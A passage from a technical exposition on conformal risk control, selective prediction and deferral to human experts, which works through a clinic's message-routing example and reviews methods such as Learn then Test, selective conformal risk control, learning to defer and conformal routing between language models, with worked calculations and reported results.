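The term $B/(n+1)$ comes from assigning the new case the worst possible loss in advance, just as the clinic counted its unseen message as a miss. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. To prove this, we first consider the λ we would choose if all $n+1$ losses were known. The average loss would then be at most α, and so would the expected loss on the new case, since it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. The actual choice of λ is at least as cautious, so its expected loss can't be higher. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

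In a test on images of gut polyps, the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the predicted region missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. In a test on photographs with up to 80 kinds of object, using 4,000 calibration images, the average share of missed objects was 9.96%.

For a gate, the loss can be 1 when the system acts and errs, and 0 otherwise. Raising the confidence cut-off can only remove such errors, so the method applies. With 999 calibration messages and α = 0.03, the clinic uses the lowest cut-off at which at most 29 messages are both accepted and misrouted, since (29 + 1)/1,000 = 0.03. The singleton gate also limits the probability of acting and erring to α, but its α also has to cover misses in larger sets, where the system defers anyway.

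Bai and Jin use e-values to get the same kind of guarantee. They use the calibration data to compute a number $W \ge 0$ for each new case such that $\mathbb{E}[LW] \le 1$. The system acts only when $W \ge 1/\alpha$, so $A \le \alpha W$ and therefore $\mathbb{E}[AL] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[LW] \le \alpha$. Under a standard rule from multiple testing, the system can act on $r$ cases in a batch of $m$ if each has $W \ge m/(\alpha r)$, which limits selective deployment risk to α. The method needs only exchangeable data and allows losses between 0 and 1, such as the scaled error in the predicted length of a hospital stay.

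Conformal risk control can't be applied directly to the selective risk. The requirement that selective risk be at most α is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(L-\alpha)\big] \le 0$$

so a wrong action adds $1-\alpha$, a right one subtracts α and a deferral adds nothing. A stricter cut-off may defer a message that the classifier would have routed correctly, and the loss for that message then rises from −α to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise in this way, their procedure may exceed the target by almost any amount. Their remedy is to replace each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter cut-off. Here that removes all the credit for right answers, and the only gate that passes defers everything.

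*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a milder one that applies the worst-value rule to the average loss instead. The clinic would then choose the loosest cut-off that met the error target on the calibration data, provided all stricter cut-offs met it too. The milder remedy's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

### Certifying one cut-off

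Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the problem as one of hypothesis testing, so the risk does not have to fall steadily as the cut-off rises. Their method has three steps:

1. For each candidate cut-off, state the hypothesis that its risk is above the target α.
2. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration cases.
3. Keep the cut-offs whose hypotheses the test rejects, with a correction for the number of tests.

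With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, every remaining cut-off has a risk of at most α. If none remains, the method gives no guarantee. The 2% error guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported for ImageNet in 2017 also holds with high probability.

Suppose the clinic fixes a single cut-off of 0.95 in advance and then labels a fresh random sample of messages. It looks only at those that pass the cut-off and takes their number, $n$, as given, which avoids the difficulty of a random denominator. If the messages are independent draws, each accepted one is wrong with probability equal to the selective risk. If that risk were 1% or more, the chance that all $n$ answers are correct would be at most $0.99^n$, which is 5.004% for 298 messages and 4.954% for 299. If all the accepted calibration cases are correct, the clinic therefore needs 299 of them to certify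 a selective risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

If there are errors, the clinic needs more cases. The p-value is then the probability of seeing so few errors in $n$ cases if the risk were exactly at the target. For 95% confidence, the numbers of accepted cases are:

| Target selective risk | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
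| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Each column is a separate plan. The clinic has to choose its sample size beforehand, because labeling messages until the count looks good would give it several chances to pass.

A gate whose true selective risk is below 1% can still fail the test. If the risk is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 299 cases is only 22%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A user who wants a good chance of certifying that the risk is at most 1% therefore needs either a gate with a risk well below 1% or a larger sample.

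Only accepted cases count, so if a gate acts on 60% of messages, about 500 messages must be labelled to get 299 accepted cases. A clinic that relied on its random audits, which label about 30 routed messages in every 1,000, would need about 10,000 messages.

The choice of p-value matters too. *Learn then Test* uses the exact binomial calculation above for right-or-wrong answers. A more general formula, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out, works for any loss between 0 and 1. With $n$ cases and an average loss $\hat{R}$ below the target, the p-value is

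$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat{R})^2}$$

With no errors and a 1% target, this formula requires 14,979 accepted cases instead of 299, because it doesn't account for the error rate varying less from sample to sample when errors are rare.

### Choosing among many cut-offs

The 299-case calculation fails if the clinic tries many gates on the same messages and keeps the one that looks best. Suppose it tests 20 unrelated gates, each with a selective risk just above 1%, on 299 accepted messages each. Each gate has about a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 64%. The problem is smaller but still present for cut-offs on a single confidence score, because they accept many of the same messages and tend to pass or fail together.

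The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 cut-offs, each has to pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which needs 597 accepted cases without an error. With 1,001 cut-offs, each needs 986.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this problem. The clinic orders its cut-offs before looking at the labels, for example from strict to loose, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. But a very strict cut-off may accept fewer than 299 messages, and starting there would end the search at once. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out any cut-off that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. If several cut-offs pass, the clinic may use the same data to choose among them, and would normally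 take the one that accepts the most messages.

The method can also enforce two limits together. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined a detector of unfamiliar images with prediction sets for the rest, using CIFAR-10 photographs. They required that at most 5% of familiar images get no set and that at most 1% of the sets returned miss the true label, both with 90% confidence. They accepted a pair of cut-offs only if both of its p-values were small enough. With 8,000 calibration images, the system met both limits at the intended rate, and it flagged over 99% of shrunken ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar. A detector of this kind might also flag the supplier's invoice that the clinic's classifier routes with high confidence.

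### Recalibrating on the selected cases

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, leave the gate alone and change the sets. They aim for selection-conditional coverage:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X) \mid \text{the rule selects } X\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Jin and Candès set α to 0.01 on a drug-discovery dataset. More than 30% of the prediction sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong. This is compatible with 99% coverage overall if such sets make up no more than about 3% of the total.

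For the clinic, the method would work as follows:

1. Build ordinary prediction sets and select the new messages with a singleton.
2. For each selected message, find the calibration messages that the rule would also have selected if they had been in its place.
3. Compute a cut-off from this reference set alone and build a new prediction set.

Given the selection, the reference messages and the new one are exchangeable, so the usual argument from ranks applies. The selection rule can be complicated, such as picking the 50 most urgent messages in a batch or solving a scheduling problem, provided the order of the calibration cases makes no difference. In Jin and Ren's experiments on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary prediction sets had too much or too little coverage for the selected cases, while the recalibrated sets met the target.

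The new sets need not be singletons. If the clinic's original singletons were right 85% of the time and the target is 90%, the cut-off rises until some messages regain a second department. If the clinic then acts only on the messages that still have a single department, it has made a second selection, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The method is better suited to users who will read the sets for the selected cases than to those who need a system to act alone.

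### Calibrating acceptance and set size in two stages

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026; first posted in December 2025) combines a rule for accepting cases with prediction sets for the accepted cases. The user chooses a minimum acceptance rate ξ and a maximum risk α. The first stage uses a confidence cut-off to accept at least a share ξ of cases. The second stage applies conformal risk control to the accepted calibration cases to set the size of the prediction sets.

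Ordinary calibration would break exchangeability here because it would use the calibration cases, but not the new case, to help set the first cut-off. One version of the method, SCRC-T, therefore includes the new case's confidence when it computes that cut-off, and repeats the calculation for every new case. It needs only exchangeable data, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. The other version, SCRC-I, computes both cut-offs once. It assumes independent draws and limits the risk with probability $1-\delta$, using safety margins that shrink as the calibration set grows.

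Xu and colleagues' printed rule for the second stage allows a total loss of up to $\lceil (m+1)\alpha \rceil - 1$ on $m$ accepted cases. It should round $(m+1)\alpha$ down, not up. With 14 accepted cases and α = 0.1, the printed rule allows one miss, which gives coverage of 13/15, or 86.7%, instead of the target 90% if the scores have no ties. The excess risk is always below $1/(m+1)$, so it is negligible with thousands of accepted cases.

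The experiments used CIFAR-10 and retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. On both datasets, accepted images had much smaller sets than rejected ones. On CIFAR-10, with ξ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, SCRC-I had a risk of about 9.6%, and its sets contained 2.45 of the ten labels on average. With 10,000 calibration images and δ = 0.05, the printed safety margins should hold the risk among accepted images below 8%, so the experiment seems to have used smaller margins.

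The guarantee covers sets rather than single answers. A risk of 10% with 2.45 labels per set is weak evidence of how often the top label is right, and a system that has to take one action can't use such a set directly. Xu and colleagues also search for the first cut-off that gives the smallest sets, and they state that their main theorem doesn't cover the result.

### Certifying risk, acceptance and utility together

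A low selective risk may come from a gate that hardly ever acts. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) observes that the methods it reviews maximise or report the acceptance rate instead of guaranteeing it along with the selective risk. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee for both and add a third quantity, utility. If each action has value $v$ and each deferral costs $c$, utility is

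$$\mathbb{E}\big[Av - c(1-A)\big]$$

The user splits the data into three parts, one to train the model, one to choose a list of $m$ candidate settings and one for the certificate. A setting is a pair of cut-offs, one for acceptance and one for the model's output. For each setting, the method computes

1. an upper bound on the average of $Z = A(L-\alpha)$, which shows that the selective risk is at most α if the bound is zero or less,
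2. a lower bound on the acceptance rate, and
3. a lower bound on utility.

The procedure discards settings that fail the risk limit or fall short of the minimum acceptance rate $\pi_{\min}$, then returns the one with the highest utility bound. If none is left, it reports that the task is infeasible. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, so choosing the best setting needs no further correction. The loss doesn't have to fall as the sets grow, but the data must be independent draws, and the certificate requires at least $32\ln(32m/\delta)/\pi_{\min}$ cases.

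For losses between 0 and 1, the test for risk is

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}_Z^2\ln(64m/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(64m/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \le 0$$

where $\bar{Z}$ and $\hat{\sigma}_Z^2$ are the average and variance of $Z$ in the sample. Suppose the clinic tries 20 settings with a 1% target and 95% confidence, and the setting it hopes to use accepts 60% of messages and makes no errors. The inequality then holds only with about 4,200 labelled messages, 2,500 of them accepted. The exact binomial test with Bonferroni's correction needed 597 accepted messages. It applies only to right-or-wrong answers and gives no bound on acceptance or utility, but for a clinic with few labels the difference is large.

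Yu and Liu's tests used looser targets. With 33,000 ImageNet images, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, they could certify acceptance rates of at most 27.5% for the weakest of three networks and 82.9% for the strongest. A standard bound certified nothing. A better version of that bound, which uses the observed acceptance rate, matched their highest rates but certified fewer of the stricter settings. On a task that labels every pixel of a photograph, with 4,000 images and a 10% limit, the method found a usable setting in 29 of 30 random splits. The median certified acceptance rate was 22.1%, so the certified system would defer almost four in five images. On another dataset, ADE20K, only 1,500 images were available, fewer than the 2,712 the theorem requires, and the standard bound did better.

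Yu and Liu claim to be the first to certify all three quantities after a search over settings. *Learn then Test* had already guaranteed the first two jointly in its CIFAR-10 example, which limited both the share of familiar images that received no prediction set and the error rate among the sets returned.

### When to certify the gate and when to use sets

If a system acts on a single answer that nobody checks, and the user has a limit for the error rate of those actions, a certified cut-off is better than a set-size gate. Certifying a cut-off requires a random sample of labelled cases, including some on which the system would act. With only 19 labelled messages, the clinic can't certify even a 10% selective risk, because that takes 29 accepted cases. It could still use the singleton gate at α = 0.1 if it accepts a 10% limit, on average over calibration sets, on how often the system both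 acts and errs.

A user who likes the singleton gate can also certify it. The clinic would keep the conformal cut-off fixed, label a new sample and count the mistakes among the singletons. The table of required cases applies unchanged, because the test doesn't depend on how the gate selects cases.

A certificate applies to the population that supplied the calibration cases. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift, but the binomial calculation no longer holds if the messages change. For monitoring a system in use, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often the user checks it. The clinic would still have to label some of the messages it routes.

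Prediction sets remain useful after a deferral because they narrow the expert's choices. A clerk who receives message B with the set {1, 2} has two departments to consider instead of four. But the sets for deferred messages may fall short of their nominal coverage. Suppose 1,000 sets have 90% coverage overall, and the gate routes 600 messages, only six of which have sets that omit the right department. The other 94 misses are then among the 400 deferred messages, so the clerk's lists contain the right department only 76.5% of the time. Jin and Ren's method can correct this if the clinic treats deferral as the selection rule and calibrates the deferred messages' sets on messages that the gate would also have deferred. This restores 90% coverage but makes the clerk's lists longer.

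## Deferring to people

When a gate defers a case, the outcome depends on the person who receives it. Clerks and doctors make mistakes, although Chow's rule in its simplest form assumes they are always right. A system can give the person the case without advice, show them the prediction set and let them answer freely, or require them to choose an answer from the set.

### Coverage when people make mistakes

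Without advice, the coverage guarantee has no bearing on the person's answer, and accuracy on deferred cases is whatever the person achieves alone. If the person must choose from the set, a correct answer requires that the set contain the truth and that the person pick it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{P}(Y \in \mathcal{C}) \times \mathbb{P}(\text{person picks } Y \mid Y \in \mathcal{C})$$

If the sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time and a person choosing from them picks it in 90% of those cases, the person's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and even a perfect expert limited to the sets could not exceed 95%.

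A person who is free to choose outside the set can also be right when the set omits the truth. If this happens in 30% of such cases, accuracy rises to 0.855 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 87%. But people who may overrule the set will sometimes do so when it contains the truth. If that lowers their accuracy on those cases from 90% to 88%, overall accuracy falls to 85.1%, slightly below the 85.5% for restricted choice. The sets contain the truth 19 times as often as they omit it, so a small loss of accuracy when they contain it can outweigh a much larger gain when they omit it.

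Restricting the choice is riskier after a gate has removed the easy cases. In the example of 1,000 messages with 90% coverage overall, the sets for the 400 deferred messages had 76.5% coverage. A clerk who must choose from those sets, and who picks the right department 90% of the time when the set includes it, routes 275 of the 400 correctly, while a clerk with 80% accuracy and no advice routes 320 correctly.

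### Restricted choice

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared restricted and free choice on 1,200 noisy photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of object. Under restricted choice, participants could pick only labels in the prediction set, unless it was empty. Under free choice, they could also select "Other" to see the remaining labels. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, gave 194,407 answers. The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time, and people alone 76.0%. Restricted choice led to higher accuracy than free choice at every competitive error level.

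Finding the error level that gives the most accurate answers takes experiment. A higher error level gives smaller sets, which omit the truth more often but make it easier to pick when they contain it. When the set contains the truth, a person might pick it 85% of the time at 98% coverage, 90% at 95% coverage and 93% at 90% coverage. Overall accuracy would then be 83.3%, 85.5% and 83.7%, so the middle setting would be best.

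Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez treat the search for this setting as a bandit problem over the possible cut-offs. With 120 calibration photographs, there are only 120 of these. They assume that someone who picks the truth from a set would have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who fails would also have failed with a larger set. One person's answer can then be used to infer the results for many other cut-offs. This replaces a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ in their regret bound with $\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the number of cut-offs. For 120 cut-offs, that is about a fivefold reduction, ignoring constants.

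Nobody can test the assumption directly, because seeing a photograph once affects how a person judges it the second time. But when the set contained the correct label, participants were more accurate on average with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs.

Restricting people to the options in a prediction set can raise their average accuracy and still cause harm, by making them wrong in cases they would have gotten right alone. Suppose a person gets 760 of 1,000 cases right without help and 855 with restricted choice. If the sets omit the truth in 50 cases, and the person would have solved 30 of those alone, the net gain of 95 is 125 new correct answers minus 30 lost ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines how to limit such losses.

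### Free choice

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which participants could always choose any label. They received no help, the model's three most probable labels, or a conformal set built with the regularised adaptive score. The conformal sets had about the same coverage as the lists of three, and participants shown either were told the coverage. Each of the nine combinations of task and condition had 50 participants, who each answered 50 or 100 questions after 20 practice questions.

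In the table, the gain is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Labels | Model alone | Coverage: three labels; conformal | Average conformal set size | Gain of conformal sets over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0%; 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4%; 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
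| Types of name in sentences | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3%; 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets gave significantly higher accuracy than the lists of three in every task. The gains over no help were larger, between 0.8 and 1.0. Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan by replacing one dataset that turned out to contain many non-English sentences, and by using one-sided $t$-tests instead of an analysis of variance. The weakest result, for emotions, had a $p$-value of 0.02.

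The model alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on emotions and names, but not on photographs, which participants saw for only 0.22 seconds. On emotions, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal sets and 55.4% for people with three labels. The emotion sets contained the correct label 91.8% of the time, so when it was in the set, people picked it at most about 64% of the time.

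People chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should, for example 92% of the time for emotions. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set, but the matching rates alone don't show this. If people had chosen an answer outside the set in 8% of cases regardless of whether the set was wrong, they would have rejected a set containing the correct answer in about 7.4% of all cases and a set omitting it in only 0.6%.

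Participants did not see the model's ranking of the labels or its probabilities, and no group saw only the model's top answer. The trial therefore shows that conformal sets are better than fixed lists of three, but it does not show whether they are better than simpler displays of uncertainty.

### What a set tells a decision maker

That gap matters because a set does not indicate which of its labels is most likely. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that calibrated probabilities lead a rational person directly to the best action, whereas people can use a set in several ways. In an image-labelling study they cite, some participants formed their own judgement and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options from the start.

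These strategies can lead to different actions. Suppose a clerk receives the set {1, 2} with a stated coverage of 90%, having earlier given the four departments probabilities of 0.50, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. A clerk who is checking a judgement might divide the 90% in proportion to these beliefs, giving department 1 a probability of 0.75 and department 2 a probability of 0.15. A clerk who is narrowing the options might forget the earlier beliefs and give each of the two departments 0.50.

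Now suppose that department 2 handles urgent messages. Sending one of its messages to department 1 loses 60 minutes, while the opposite mistake loses 20. Messages for departments 3 and 4 lose the same time either way, so they don't affect the choice. If the probabilities are 0.75 for department 1 and 0.15 for department 2, choosing department 1 has an expected loss of 9 minutes and choosing department 2 has one of 15, so the clerk picks department 1. If the two departments are equally likely, the expected losses are 30 and 10 minutes, and the clerk picks department 2. A clerk who wants to limit the worst possible loss also picks department 2. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are the best form of advice for people who want to limit the worst possible loss, but not everyone wants to decide that way.

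The 90% coverage is an average, so applying it to this set is a mistake. Hullman and colleagues found the same mistake in applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized".

Some experts have information that the model lacks. A doctor, for example, may notice a patient's manner, which is not in the record. Calibrated probabilities can then mislead the doctor, because they are correct only given the model's inputs. Research since the 1950s has found that people without such extra information tend to do worse on average than statistical models, and the results for emotions and names fit this pattern. The case for deferral is therefore strongest when the expert knows something the model doesn't, but an expert who must choose from the prediction set can't use that knowledge to give the right answer when the set omits it.

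### Choosing among several experts

A system with several experts must also decide whom to ask. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) accept the model's answer when the prediction set contains only one label and otherwise use the set to pick an expert. For each expert, they compute the share of correct answers among past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer belong to the new case's prediction set. They call this score segregativity and send the case to the expert with the highest score.

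For the set {1, 2}, suppose clerk P has handled 40 messages from those two departments, answered 1 or 2 every time and been right 30 times. P's score is 75%. Clerk Q has handled 60 such messages and answered 3 or 4 for 20 of them. Q was right on 38 of the other 40, for a score of 95%, so the message goes to Q. This is a good choice if Q must pick from the set. If Q can pick any department, P would be better, because Q's record on these messages is only 38 out of 60, or 63%. In the experiments, the experts' answers were not limited to the set.

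The main alternative is learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains the gate jointly with the model, using examples that experts have also answered. If $A$ is 1 when the system acts, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $\tilde{Y}$ is the expert's, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y} \ne Y\} + (1-A)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tilde{Y} \ne Y\}\big]$$

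The ideal gate defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. A set-size gate doesn't use the expert's accuracy. It would defer message B to a clerk who was right about such messages only 40% of the time, even though the model's top answer has a probability of 0.48. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, so researchers use a smoother substitute. Later versions choose among several experts or start from a trained classifier.

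Bary and colleagues tested their method with three networks on two datasets: small photographs with ten possible labels (CIFAR10-H) and skin images with seven possible labels (HAM10000). The table compares their method with the strongest trained competitor overall, a method by Verma and colleagues that starts from a trained classifier. Ranges in the table cover the results from the three networks.

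| | Photographs: routing by sets | Photographs: learning to defer | Skin images: routing by sets | Skin images: learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.2–99.5% | 99.6% | 89.6–90.8% | 89.2–90.2% |
| Share of cases deferred | 49–64% | 100% | 32–39% | 7–15% |
| Labels needed from each expert | 1,500 | 50,000 | 840 | 8,000 |

Routing by sets needs far fewer expert labels, and a clinic can add or remove an expert without retraining anything. Bary and colleagues report up to 91.3% fewer labels for equal accuracy on the photographs, comparing 1,500 labels with the 17,196 that Verma's method needed without a pretrained classifier. With a pretrained classifier, Verma's method needed 11,407, so the reduction falls to 87%.

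On the skin images, fewer labels at the start meant more deferrals later. With one network, the nine experts together provided 64,440 fewer labels, but the system deferred 24 more cases in every 100. If a label and a deferred case take equal time, the extra deferrals cancel out the time saved on labelling after about 270,000 cases.

The comparison also relied partly on simulated experts. All nine skin experts were simulated. Real people had labelled the test photographs, but Bary and colleagues generated the experts' training answers from the rates at which people confuse one class with another, so those answers did not show which photographs within a class are hard for people. Learning to defer can use differences in difficulty within a class when they exist, whereas routing by sets assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases of a class.

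### Sets that a person and a model build together

In all these arrangements, the model produces its set first. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, reverse the order. A person proposes a set of plausible answers, $H$, and the model refines it into a final set, $\mathcal{C}$. They set two requirements:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \notin \mathcal{C} \mid Y \in H) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{P}(Y \in \mathcal{C} \mid Y \notin H) \ge 1-\delta$$

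Low counterfactual harm limits how often the model removes a correct answer that the person already had. Complementarity requires the model to recover at least a share $1-\delta$ of the correct answers that the person missed.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both requirements use two cut-offs on the label's probability, one for labels the person proposed and one for all others. For example, the clinic might keep a proposed department if its probability is at least 0.10 and add another if its probability is at least 0.45. If a clerk proposes {2, 3} for message B, the clinic removes department 3, which has a probability of 0.08, and adds department 1, which has a probability of 0.48, so the final set is {1, 2}.

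To find the cut-offs, the clinic splits its calibration messages by whether the clerk's set contained the truth and calibrates each group separately. This is Mondrian conformal prediction with two categories, and the usual rank argument gives both guarantees. The second cut-off uses only the messages where the clerk's set missed the truth, so a more accurate clerk leaves fewer of them. If the clerk's sets contain the truth 93% of the time, only about 70 of 1,000 calibration messages remain for this cut-off.

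The experiments used photographs and synthetic patient records. The table gives coverage and average set size when the person proposed a single label. The model's own sets had about the same coverage as the combined sets, so the comparison is mainly of set size.

| Task and model | Person alone | Combined | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, heavy noise | 72.5%; 1.00 | 88.2%; 1.36 | 88.3%; 1.48 |
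| Photographs, lighter noise | 92.6%; 1.00 | 97.6%; 1.43 | 97.6%; 2.27 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-5 | 71%; 1.00 | 91%; 1.59 | 91%; 1.76 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o | 71%; 1.00 | 90%; 2.84 | 88%; 4.64 |

For the heavily distorted photographs, Noorani and colleagues list ε as 0.05 and δ as 0.70. Those values would give coverage of about 0.725 × 0.95 + 0.275 × 0.30, or 77%. The measured coverage was 88%, which fits only if 0.70 is the recovery rate, $1-\delta$.

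No one worked with the model live. For the photographs, the "person" was the most common answer among several annotators, which is probably more reliable than one annotator's answer. For the diagnoses, the "person" was a list from a rule-based system. The results show that a model can combine two sources of information efficiently, but not what people would do with the final sets.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) tested this with people in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. The person and the model exchange messages and sets over several rounds, and the user defines what counts as harm. A rule might protect every answer the person has ever proposed, or only those in the latest set. After each problem, the system receives the correct answer and adjusts its cut-offs, much as adaptive conformal inference does, so the limits hold in the long run however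 people behave. The limits are shares of all problems, so if people have the correct answer in half of them, a 5% limit on harm allows the model to omit it in 10% of that half.

Fifty participants each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second, proposed three consecutive numbers, saw the model's set, looked again for half a second and revised their proposal. The model then gave a second set before their final answer. With a 5% limit on harm, people whose first proposal included the correct number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the model's set included it and 35.3% of the time when it did not. In the group with a 30% limit, people whose first proposal missed the correct number added it 35.8% of the time when the model's set included it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

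Part of each difference may come from the images, because the model probably omitted the correct answer more often on hard images, where people were also more likely to go wrong. The random assignment of participants to different limits gives better evidence of an effect. People dropped correct answers more often under the looser limit on harm, and under the stricter requirement for complementarity they more often recovered correct answers they had missed. Still, almost two-thirds of people didn't adopt the correct answer they had missed when the model supplied it.

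### Hard cases and limited time

Deferred cases tend to be hard for people as well. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants without help were slower and less accurate on questions where the model's sets were larger. A clinic that tests its clerks on a random sample of messages will therefore overestimate how well they handle deferred ones. If a clerk handles 98% of the 600 easy messages and 80% of the 400 hard ones correctly, the test will show about 91% accuracy. The clinic would then expect 37 mistakes among the deferred messages, but the clerk would make 80.

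The sets also helped participants most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient setting for the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Accuracy at each set size stayed about the same, and the overall drop came mainly from there being fewer single-label sets. If a system acts on single-label sets itself and defers the rest, people never see the sets that help most, so the average gains in the trial probably overstate how much the sets help after a deferral.

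Experts also have limited time, and the trial found no consistent evidence that sets make people faster. At six minutes per message, the clinic's 400 deferred messages take 40 hours. Routing by past confusions can make the time shortage worse for individual clerks, because it sends every message with the set {1, 2} to the same clerk. Some versions of learning to defer limit each expert's workload.

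If the clerks have only 20 hours, the clinic has to loosen the gate or let 200 messages wait. The better choice depends on how much more accurate the clerks are than the classifier on those messages. If the classifier would misroute 50 of the 200 and the clerks 40, another 20 hours of work would prevent only ten mistakes.

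## Language models and open-ended answers

A language model can replace the clinic's classifier without changing the conformal method. The prompt contains the patient's message and lists the four departments as options A to D. The model computes a raw score for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Applying the softmax to the scores of the four letters gives each department a probability, and the nonconformity score is again one minus that probability. Kumar and colleagues built prediction sets for multiple-choice questions in 2023. The method's limits still apply, so singletons can be wrong more often than α.

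### Sending hard questions to a reasoning model

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of the prediction set to choose between two models. The first answers immediately, while the second is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps and costs more to run. If the first model's set contains exactly one answer, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the reasoning model.

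The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B and a reasoning model of the same size. For the two routing rules, the second figure is the share of output tokens saved compared with using only the reasoning model.

| Questions | Qwen alone | Reasoning model alone | Routing by set size | Routing by top probability, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 46.9% | 93.4% | 92.4%; 22.8% | 89.8%; 23.3% |
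| High-school statistics | 31.5% | 84.3% | 84.7%; 7.3% | 85.2%; 5.8% |
| College mathematics | 36.2% | 83.8% | 82.5%; 7.5% | 81.3%; 8.8% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 44.9% | 59.9% | 59.5%; 21.7% | 60.1%; 16.5% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 25.2% | 44.0% | 44.7%; 7.9% | 45.2%; 3.4% |
| Science and engineering | 30.4% | 79.0% | 77.3%; 7.5% | 79.4%; 0.6% |

Set size clearly carries information about difficulty. On elementary mathematics, choosing the model at random saved 19.8% of tokens but lowered accuracy to 84.4%. The comparison with the probability threshold is less clear, because Su and colleagues didn't compare the two rules at equal savings or report thresholds below 0.6. Routing also helped where the first model was more accurate. On Chinese chemistry questions, Qwen was right 82.1% of the time and the reasoning model 71.6%, while the router reached 82.9% and saved 68% of the tokens.

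The user doesn't choose α. Su and colleagues try many values and keep the one that maximises

$$3H_{\text{sizes}} + H_{\text{single}}$$

where $H_{\text{sizes}}$ is the entropy of the distribution of set sizes and $H_{\text{single}}$ is the entropy of the split between singletons and all other sets. This favours an α at which sizes vary widely and neither model gets nearly all the questions. They calculate it from the sets for the test questions themselves. That takes no labels, but the coverage theorem assumes a value of α chosen before anyone sees those questions.

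Even with α fixed in advance, coverage would only loosely limit the error rate among the answers that the first model gives. When Su and colleagues paired DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, V3 kept 45.3% of the questions, and the pair was more accurate than either model alone. At α = 0.2, a level they use in another demonstration, V3 could give wrong singletons on 20% of all questions, which would be 44% (0.2/0.453) of the answers it gave. The guarantee places no limit on R1's errors.

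### Routing from the question alone

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, make the same criticism. CP-Router's guarantee concerns coverage over all inputs, but a user wants to know how often the cheaper model fails on the questions it keeps. They also object that CP-Router must run the cheaper model on every question, including those it then passes on.

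Their own gate, which they presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses only the text of the question. An embedding model converts the text into 768 numbers, and a logistic regression uses them to estimate the probability that the cheaper model is safe to use. A calibration set then determines how high this estimate must be for the gate to choose the cheaper model. The same exact binomial calculation that certified the clinic's cut-off limits the failure rate here with 90% confidence.

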